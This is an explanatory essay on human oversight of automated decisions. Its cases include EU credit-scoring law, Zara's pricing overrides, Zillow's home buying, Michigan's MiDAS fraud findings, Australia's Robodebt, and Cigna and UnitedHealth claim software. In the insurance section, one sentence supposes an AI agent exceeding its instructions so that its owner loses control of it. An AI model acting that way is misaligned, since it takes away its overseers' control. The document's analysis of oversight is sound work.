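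Under the judgment, a bank employee's signature does not take a score outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and it left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring provided a valid exception. To show that its officers really decide, a lender would need evidence of what they consider and how often they depart from the score.

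The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply to the system rather than to individual decisions. Annex III classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the lender to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

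Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply with a human on the loop, provided that the overseer can really intervene, but it would still have separate duties under the GDPR. The oversight rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. European lenders that keep their loan officers until then may distrust their models, or they may not want to break up a team that the new rules could require them to rebuild.

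## Managers who overrule pricing systems, and Zillow's home buying

European law may require a lender to let its staff overrule a credit score. Few laws specify who must set retail prices, but many retailers still let managers overrule their pricing software. The American property company Zillow, by contrast, relied less on the people who checked its software's offers for homes as it tried to buy faster in 2021. By November it was closing its home-buying business and writing off hundreds of millions of dollars.

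### Zara's clearance sales

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion chain Zara clears its unsold stock over ten to twelve weeks. A manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut and by how much. Until 2007, managers made these decisions informally. In *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, Caro and Gallien (2011) describe how they then worked with Zara's pricing team to design a system that forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in Belgium and Ireland, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

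Zara let managers override its pricing system. Their pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the system's advice willingly. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that many did not. During the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them. Caro had helped design the system, so he was not a disinterested observer.

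When managers overrode the system, they usually set a lower price, typically by cutting one it had recommended leaving alone. Before they had the system, managers had cut a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they seem to have kept this rule in mind. Each extra week the stock would take to sell raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. Yet the prices that earn the most revenue sometimes leave clothes unsold, which is hard for a manager to accept when the weekly report shows unsold stock so prominently.

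The number of decisions managers had to make also affected how often they overrode the software. For each additional price category within a group of products, managers of Zara's own shops were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override it. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. When they had more work, managers of Zara's own shops apparently went back to their old rule, while franchise managers let the software decide. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own shops, who set prices together at headquarters, may have felt more need to prove themselves to colleagues.

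Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what managers saw. In summer 2011 it began to show them their clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have fetched at full price, but this made no detectable difference. A year later it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, and adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to the others. Managers probably couldn't tell whether a score such as 55 was good until they had something to compare it with.

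The evidence for this second change is reasonable but not conclusive. Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so the estimate holds only if adherence in the two kinds of country would otherwise have moved in parallel. Adherence rose 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell almost five among those who had followed it most. Some of that would have happened anyway, because people with an extreme score in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

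### Where merchants beat the software

The Zara study explains why managers overrode the system, but it does not measure what each override cost. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured the effect of overrides on profit in an experiment at a car-parts retailer, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). Overall, merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the software's decisions. The merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining.

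A likely reason is that newer products have short sales histories, so merchants can know things about them that the data do not yet show. The trade-credit lenders in the previous section also improved on a model mainly where it had little information. If this explanation is right, a retailer could let merchants overrule the software on newer products and end that permission as sales data build up.

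### What an override reveals

An override shows that a manager preferred a different decision, but not why. One manager may cut a price because they distrust the software, another because they know a rival is about to open next door, and a third because they want an empty stockroom. A company that assumes all three distrust the software will waste effort persuading people who already believe it is accurate.

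The pattern across many overrides is more informative than any single one. If managers are using private knowledge, their overrides should improve results, especially where the software has little data. If they just distrust the software, there is no obvious reason for their overrides to lean in one direction. At Zara, 58% of overrides in own-shop countries and 72% in franchise countries set a lower price than the system recommended. It seems more likely that managers had a different goal from the system's than that they generally distrusted it. Their goal does not seem to have been selfish, since cutting prices too far reduced the revenue their pay depended on.

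In other cases managers do have something personal to gain. *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, a paper by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in *The Accounting Review*, tests this with staff appraisals. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with help from an algorithm. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only 42% did when it recommended a low one. Managers received a high or low recommendation at random and the employee was hypothetical, so neither a general distrust of algorithms nor private knowledge of the employee can explain the gap. Managers' reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

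Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one, although similar freedom had made people in laboratory experiments more willing to use a forecasting model. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the figure to 63%. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood the algorithm. Changing the rating itself would have been a more direct way to soften it, and that option had no effect, so a wish to soften the rating probably doesn't explain the increase.

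Any company can make a similar comparison with its own records by separating recommendations its staff would welcome from those they would not. In this experiment, an overall figure of about 50% would have hidden the difference.

### How Zillow changed who set its offers

Zillow has published computer estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. At first, owners asked for an offer, and a property expert often checked it. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reports that in February 2021 Zillow turned the Zestimate into a standing offer on more than 500,000 homes, relying solely on its software. After an owner accepted, an inspector visited to confirm the facts about the home before Zillow paid.

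Most of the detail about what happened next comes from a shareholder lawsuit. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the allegations without deciding whether they were true. The shareholders say that Zillow was missing its home-buying targets and concluded that its software was underestimating how fast prices would rise. It then began "Project Ketchup", which added increases called overlays to the software's prices. The overlays allegedly raised offers above the software's figure and well above what Zillow's own pricing analysts recommended. The 2022 order puts the average increase at 4 to 8 percentage points, while the same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2024) mentions increases of up to 7%.

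| 2021 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| February | Software alone makes standing offers | Press report, quoting Zillow executives |
| Late May to August | Managers raise offers above the prices from software and analysts | Shareholders |
| Following quarter | Purchases more than double | Shareholders |
| 18 October | Zillow pauses new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations | Zillow |
| 2 November | Zillow announces the closure of Zillow Offers | Zillow |

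If the shareholders are right, trusting an algorithm too much was only part of what happened at Zillow. The company gave less weight to human judgement about individual homes, first when software began making offers without an expert and then when the overlays overrode the analysts. But it increasingly let executives' judgement about how many homes to buy override both the analysts and the software's prices.

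Zillow disputes the shareholders' account and told the US Supreme Court that the lead shareholder had misstated the evidence (Zillow, 2026). The company agreed to a $212.5 million settlement in October 2026, three weeks after the Court declined to hear its appeal (Bishop, 2026). If a judge approves the deal, no trial will test the claims about overlays. One part of the story has better support, because Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace" (The Real Deal, 2021).

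Zillow (2021) reported that its home-buying division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, including a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, put Zillow's holdings at around 9,800 homes, with 8,200 under contract. The write-down and the expected losses each come to roughly $30,000 per home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it seems to have overpaid by very roughly 7% or 8%.

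### Why the purchases lost money

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices, which the company had to predict three to six months ahead. WRAL TechWire reports that Zillow aimed to keep its average return, after each home's direct costs, within two percentage points of zero. In the second quarter of 2021 the return was a gain of 5.8%. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as expecting a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter, a swing of about 12 points.

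Zillow had said that the Zestimate's median error was 2% for homes on the market. That figure measures how accurately the software estimated a home's current value, not how well it could predict the price months later. Errors about individual homes also tend to cancel out across thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market does not.

Zillow could lose money even if home prices only stopped rising. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*, notes that American home prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, or about 1.5% a month. A buyer who set offers by assuming that pace would continue for another three to six months would have overpaid by about 5% to 10% if prices had stayed flat instead.

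Another possible explanation is that sellers knew more about their homes than Zillow did. An inspector would find a damp wall but might miss a noisy neighbour. Suppose the software values a group of homes at $400,000 each, when half are worth $380,000 and half $420,000. Its valuations are right on average. But if Zillow offers $400,000 for each home, and 30% of the owners of the cheaper homes accept but only 10% of the others do, three-quarters of the homes it buys will be the cheaper kind, and it will overpay by an average of $10,000, or 2.5%.

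Sellers' knowledge of their own homes could easily have used up Zillow's two-point margin, and removing the expert from standing offers may have made this problem worse. There is little direct evidence that it did, though. Sellers presumably knew their homes as well in spring, when Zillow was making money, as in autumn, so their knowledge alone cannot explain the swing.

Pressure to grow explains more. Barton set a target in 2019 of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month within five years. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reports that Zillow sold 3,036 homes in the third quarter of 2021. If the overlays added 4 to 8 points to the price of each home, they would account for a third to two-thirds of the 12-point swing. The shareholders also say that Zillow tried to recover some of the money by paying contractors less, which led contractors to turn down work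 and left unrenovated homes piling up. Each month of delay would have extended the forecast that Zillow's profit depended on.

The effects of forecast error and the pressure to grow are hard to separate completely, because the overlays were themselves a kind of forecast. Managers allegedly believed that the software was underestimating future prices, and they might have looked shrewd if the boom had continued at the same pace. But a company short of its purchasing target has a strong reason to believe whichever forecast lets it buy more. Zillow probably would not have lost money on this scale without forecast error, and the pressure to grow probably made the loss much larger.

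### A record from a rising market

Zillow's results in the spring of 2021 were a poor guide to the autumn, partly because rising prices hide overpayment. Suppose a company pays $412,000 for a home worth $400,000. If prices rise by 6% before the company resells the home, it sells for $424,000, and the company records a gain of $12,000 before costs despite having overpaid by $12,000. Zillow's chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told investors in September 2021 that "a good chunk" of the second-quarter return came from rising prices.

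That return was also evidence of a forecasting problem. It was nearly four points above the top of the range Zillow had planned for. As a test of the forecasts, missing by four points in the profitable direction is just as bad as missing by four points in the other. Companies investigate unexpected losses more readily than unexpected gains, so a system that errs in their favour can build up a reputation it has not earned. (Even the financial record was good only before overheads. One analyst calculated that Zillow Offers lost more than $72,000 for every home it sold in the last quarter of 2020.)

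Several thousand sales also provide much less evidence than they seem to when they all took place in one boom. Because the homes differed, the sales can show whether the software prices an extra bathroom correctly, but they cannot show how well it prices homes when the market slows. The car lender's experiment had the same limitation, because it ended before the pandemic.

The overlays would have made the record even harder to interpret. In a filing published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), shareholders claim that Zillow had already decided to override its pricing model when it told investors it had improved the model. If so, an investor who judged the software by Zillow's purchases that summer was partly judging the managers who had raised the prices it calculated.

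When Zillow announced the closure, it owned or had agreed to buy about 18,000 homes, roughly six times as many as it had sold in the previous quarter. So it had committed to most of them before it could learn how its new, higher offers would turn out.

More human review might not have saved Zillow's home-buying business. Orchard, another property company, told The Real Deal that its automated valuations cover about 70% of the process and that people step in when there are too few comparable homes. This is sensible for unusual homes, but a reviewer who can spot a cracked foundation may be no better than the software at predicting future prices. A limit on how many homes Zillow could buy before reselling earlier ones would have protected it better against a slowdown that affects every home at once.

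## Michigan's fraud system and Australia's Robodebt: review removed on unfit data

Zillow's bad purchases soon appeared in its accounts as losses, and it stopped buying homes. But when a government agency wrongly decides that someone owes it money, the error first appears in its accounts as money it can expect to collect. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software make such decisions for almost two years, and Australia's welfare department did much the same for more than three. Both relied on income records that could not show whether a person had been overpaid.

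### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

In October 2013 the Michigan agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. According to a federal appeals court's 2023 ruling in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. MiDAS followed fixed rules, called "logic trees", rather than learning from past cases. The agency supplied the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code.

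*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same litigation, describes the steps. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to respond if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency.

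Claimants who answered the questionnaire could still be found to have committed fraud. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes a state audit of the questionnaire, which asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. A "yes" to the first question counted as fraud, and so did a "no" if the claimant then ticked one of three particular reasons. The auditors doubted, for example, that someone who denied lying but said they needed the money had admitted to fraud.

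Fraud requires intent, and the district court found that MiDAS could not determine it. A mismatch could equally come from a claimant's honest mistake or from the employer. Employers also had a reason to distort the facts, according to a May 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor by Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, which Gerdes reproduces. An employer who said a laid-off worker had quit could be sure the agency would deny the benefit.

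A more basic fault in the wage records was that employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported theirs by the week. To compare the two, MiDAS used "income-spreading", which divided a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a worker earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other five. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $400 in each week of unemployment.

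Errors may also have entered the agency's files when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe computer. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

### What staff no longer did

In a fully automated case, nobody read the claimant's answers, telephoned the employer or considered whether a mistake was innocent. MiDAS usually made its finding at night. It then sent notices demanding repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, MiDAS began collection, which could include seizing tax refunds. Staff could take over any stage except creating the questionnaire, but when they made the finding themselves, they applied the same logic trees.

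People often missed the notices because MiDAS searched old claims. It posted messages to online accounts that people had no reason to check once their benefits had ended, or sent letters to old addresses. Kristen Mendyk's benefits ended in March 2012. MiDAS found fraud in her case three times between November 2013 and January 2014, moving each finding through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The notices went to an address she had left, and the agency later took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

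Silence was the usual basis for a finding, at least in the auditors' sample. They examined 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings that the agency made between October 2013 and March 2015. In 46 of them, the claimant had not answered the agency's request for information. (Those 46 findings concerned only 22 people, because MiDAS could make several against one claimant.)

CSG, a consulting firm that helped plan the project, advised the agency to have the software only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. However, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. CSG also recommended income-spreading where no better wage information was available, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. Examiners working under those rules might have stopped some bad findings, but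 it would have been easier for them to agree with the software.

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review that the agency finished in late 2016. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% therefore describes the cases reviewed by then, not all 53,633 that the system had flagged.

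The agency then examined cases in which staff played some part, and reported its progress in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its final totals are in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Agency's report | Cases reviewed | Who made the finding | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
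| December 2016 | 22,427 | Software alone | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | Software, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | 40,195 | Software alone | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | 22,589 | Software, then an investigator | 44% |

The final reversal rate for fully automated cases is thus 85%, based on a much larger number of cases. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. It also seems to have changed its categories, since it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 by August.

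The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefits, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount. This was the agency's account of its own errors, which it had little reason to exaggerate.

### What the human comparison can show

The difference in error rates, 85% without human involvement and 44% with it, doesn't show that human involvement roughly halved the errors. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the two groups probably differed before any investigator opened a file. An earlier agency statement, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), describes the cases with human involvement as including contact with the claimant, whereas many automated findings followed from claimants not responding.

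The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It left out anyone an investigator had cleared, so the published figures don't show what share of the software's mistakes investigators caught. Suppose MiDAS flags 100 people, of whom 15 committed fraud. If the software accuses them all, 85% of the accusations are wrong. If investigators clear 73 of the 85 innocent people, they catch 86% of the mistakes, and 12 of the remaining 27 accusations (44%) are wrong. But 44% of accusations would also be wrong if investigators received only the more suspicious cases, in which 56 people out of 100 were guilty, and cleared nobody.

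In 72% of the reversals the agency had reported by May 2017, the original finding depended on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. If those findings had stood, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. So most of the known errors in cases with staff involvement came from a rule that both staff and the software applied. Human review does little about such errors unless the reviewer may question the rule and has weekly wage records to check.

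Other errors were the kind a careful reviewer catches. In 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income over a whole year. Centrelink, the government's benefits office, paid unemployed people and students each fortnight, and the amount depended on their earnings in that fortnight. But the tax office held only their total earnings from each job over the financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had long compared the two sets of records to find possible overpayments. Its staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers when someone had worked.

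The government announced the scheme that the public came to call Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, and the department put it online in 2016. It asked people to confirm or correct their annual income on a website. If they did not respond, or could not supply fortnightly details, the system divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was issuing roughly as many notices in a week as its staff had previously handled in a year.

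A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above $100 in that fortnight. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then loses the job and claims for the other half. The tax office correctly records their income for the year as $26,000.

| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
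|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | Not claimed | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The system would bill a person $5,850 even though they had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady earnings are less likely to need unemployment benefits. The method therefore failed most often for casual and seasonal workers, and Centrelink served many of them.

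Centrelink needed fortnightly earnings but had only annual totals. Those totals were accurate, so checking them for typing errors would not have helped. By contrast, a lender that verifies an applicant's salary is at least checking the fact its decision depends on.

### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal and that removing people from the process was a key cause of the harm. Staff no longer collected payslips from employers before raising a debt, and early letters left out the phone number of the team that could have explained them. The Commission also heard evidence about people who took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

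In late 2014, before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless said that no change in the law was needed. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

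More warnings followed once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the process was producing false debts. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, decided that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed his decision nor changed its practice. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft.

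The promised savings help to explain why officials did not act on this advice. The government had included more than A$1 billion of them in its budget before the system had raised any debts online, so restoring the old checks would have left a shortfall. Later budgets expanded the scheme and raised the forecast. By the Commission's figures, the government expected to save about A$4.7 billion in total but saved about A$400 million, and it spent more than twice what it saved on running the scheme and undoing it.

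### Whose losses counted

In the calculation of when review pays, L, the loss from one wrong decision, was negative in these agencies' accounts, because a false debt looked like a gain until somebody overturned it. Paying a person to look for errors therefore seemed to cost the agencies both wages and lost collections. Michigan's outstanding debts from fraud cases reached a record $56.9 million in early 2015, according to Shaefer and Gray. They also calculated that the agency had established more than five times the usual number of fraud cases in 2014, although benefit payments were at a forty-year low after inflation. Such a rise among a shrinking group of claimants was a reason to suspect the software, but an agency looking for fraud could take it as a sign of success.

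Appeals could have corrected the accounts, but few people appealed, as also happens with refused health insurance claims. In Michigan, 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period ended in an appeal, while the final review covered 62,784 unappealed cases, so appeals made up about 7% of the two groups combined. The agency later reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings, so the lack of an appeal was very poor evidence that a finding was right. Shaefer and Gray suggested that confusing notices and missed deadlines kept people from appealing.

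Those who did appeal could still lose money while they waited. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare the original decisions void until September 2015, when it accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits all along. The hearing system was also overloaded, with a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

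Both governments had in effect moved the burden of proof to the claimant. Previously, an official who suspected an overpayment had to find evidence of it. Under the new systems, a data mismatch was enough unless the claimant disproved it, sometimes with payslips from a job that had ended years before. Most of the labour saving came from passing claimants the work of establishing what they had earned in a given week. They were less able to do this than the agencies, and did not always know they had been asked.

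Both governments could use their systems without the trust of the people affected. Ericsson's engineers could complain to the developers and, for some modules, refuse automatic routing for a time. A borrower who dislikes one lender can try another. Benefit claimants had no other agency to turn to, and the government could take the money from their tax refunds whether or not they accepted the decision. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the claimants' vulnerability was not trust, because they had not chosen it. Only managers and ministers had to be satisfied, and they saw totals of debts raised.

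Michigan was issuing automatic fraud findings within weeks of introducing MiDAS. Australia moved more gradually. The Royal Commission describes a pilot in early 2015, a manual phase from July 2015, and a limited online release in mid-2016 before the full launch later that year. But a gradual start exposes false debts only if somebody compares the results with what claimants earned in each fortnight, and staff in the manual phase could also rely on averaging. Even a very small comparison could have been enough to show that most decisions were wrong, although an insurer needs long records to show that errors are rare. If an expert with access to weekly wages and to the claimants had reworked ten randomly chosen automated findings from Michigan, they would have expected to reverse eight or nine, given the final error rate.

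### How people returned to the decision

In Michigan, people inside the agency objected before the federal government did. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". According to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped automatic fraud findings around August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, an official at the U.S. Department of Labor warned her that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make such findings. She disputed this even though she had already stopped the practice. The department formally found a violation in November.

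Trained staff have made the fraud decisions since then, and Michigan later passed a law against basing a finding solely on a discrepancy identified by computer. But a critic told Metro Times that the agency was still following many of the same abusive standards, now through people instead of software. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still received calls every day about similar problems. Both are opponents of the agency, but their claims are plausible because the 2017 review had already shown how many errors came from the rules. The agency kept MiDAS for other work, and said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace the system.

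In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings. In the separate federal case, the appeals court ruled in 2023 that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier decision had clearly established that the procedures those claimants faced were unlawful.

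After a public outcry in early 2017, the Australian department made its notices clearer and let people use bank statements as evidence, but it kept averaging the income of those who could not supply enough detail. It stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019. Days later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid.

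In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval, after lawyers argued that evidence from the Royal Commission had revealed worse conduct than the first settlement was based on.

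The most useful repair was perhaps to the data. Since December 2020, Australians on benefits have reported their pay when they receive it, and Centrelink can fill in much of the form from records that employers send to the tax office each payday. Reviewers and the software now both have figures for roughly the right period. General rules for automated decisions have come more slowly. In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, the Commission's recommendation to reform the law on such decisions, but a year later it was still consulting on what the new rules should require.

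## Health insurance claims and the fear that the system serves someone else

The benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia appeared to gain when their systems wrongly accused people. Health insurers can gain similarly, because they keep the money they wrongly refuse to pay unless a patient or doctor challenges the refusal. Patients therefore have a particular reason to fear that the system serves the insurer instead of them. In the United States, this fear has led to lawsuits against two of the largest insurers and to state laws that stop software from refusing care by itself.

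### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for a $2,000 procedure, and its policy covers 900 of them. One system wrongly refuses 25 requests and wrongly approves 25. Another wrongly refuses 50 and wrongly approves none. Both are right 95% of the time, but the first system's mistakes leave the insurer's total spending unchanged, while the second's reduce it by $100,000. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to prefer the second system, even though it wrongly refuses twice as many patients.

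Patients therefore need to know how often a system wrongly refuses care, separately from how often it wrongly approves it. Even a good record on both may not reassure them, because the supplier's incentives may have changed since. If a new contract pays more for refusals, the supplier could lower the score at which its software flags a request, and patients would probably not find out.

More testing by the insurer would not remove the fear that a claims system serves someone other than the policyholder, because the system may be doing exactly what the insurer wants. The problem is different when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because then its owner has lost control of it.

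### Doctors, insurers and suppliers

Economists call it an agency problem when one party acts for another, knows more about the work than the other does, and has interests of its own. Health insurance has several such problems. For example, patients rely on doctors to tell them what treatment they need, but a doctor paid for each service earns more by ordering more of them. Yaver (2026) sets out this argument for checking doctors' requests in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, but she criticises how Medicare now does it.

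The insurer has the opposite temptation, which is especially clear in Medicare Advantage. In this scheme, private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed sum per member, so the insurer makes more money for each day of care it avoids paying for. A software supplier has a strong direct reason to favour refusals if its contract gives it a share of the savings, but little if it receives a flat fee.

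In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden (2020) propose loyalty as a standard for such cases. By their definition, an AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and puts users' interests first. Doctors and lawyers already owe something like this to their patients and clients, but no general rule requires it of an AI system acting on someone's behalf. Aguirre and colleagues want designers to consider loyalty from the start, alongside fairness and privacy.

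The definition is harder to apply to claims software, because the insurer uses the software and the patient only receives its decision. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, ask designers to begin by identifying the people a system owes loyalty to and working out their interests. Even that first step is contentious here, because an insurer also has duties to its other members, whose premiums pay for each treatment, and a system that approved everything would serve them badly. A more realistic demand is that the system apply the coverage rules the same way whoever gains from the answer. The insurer could also publish how it pays its supplier, which would be much easier than proving that the system has no bias.

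### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The insurer Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna does not accept that combination, the software marks the claim for refusal and passes it to a doctor. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum (2023) reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and that they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

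At that speed, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months. Cigna's process would count as having a human in the loop because a doctor formally decided every claim, but the doctors could hardly have caught many of the software's errors.

Cigna said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. (They could still leave a patient with the bill.)

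Whether a second is long enough depends on what the doctor is deciding. Confirming that a code is missing from a list takes no medical training, but deciding whether a patient needed a test requires looking at that patient's records. The lawsuit that followed in July 2023 alleges that California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

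The case has moved slowly. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the plaintiffs were allowed to amend. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs could not claim PxDx had refused their treatment. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Twelve days later, the parties asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, no court had ruled on whether the reviews were lawful.

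### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute over nH Predict is more about how much freedom reviewers had than how quickly they worked. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It came from NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had let the algorithm's predictions replace doctors' judgement and cut off care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

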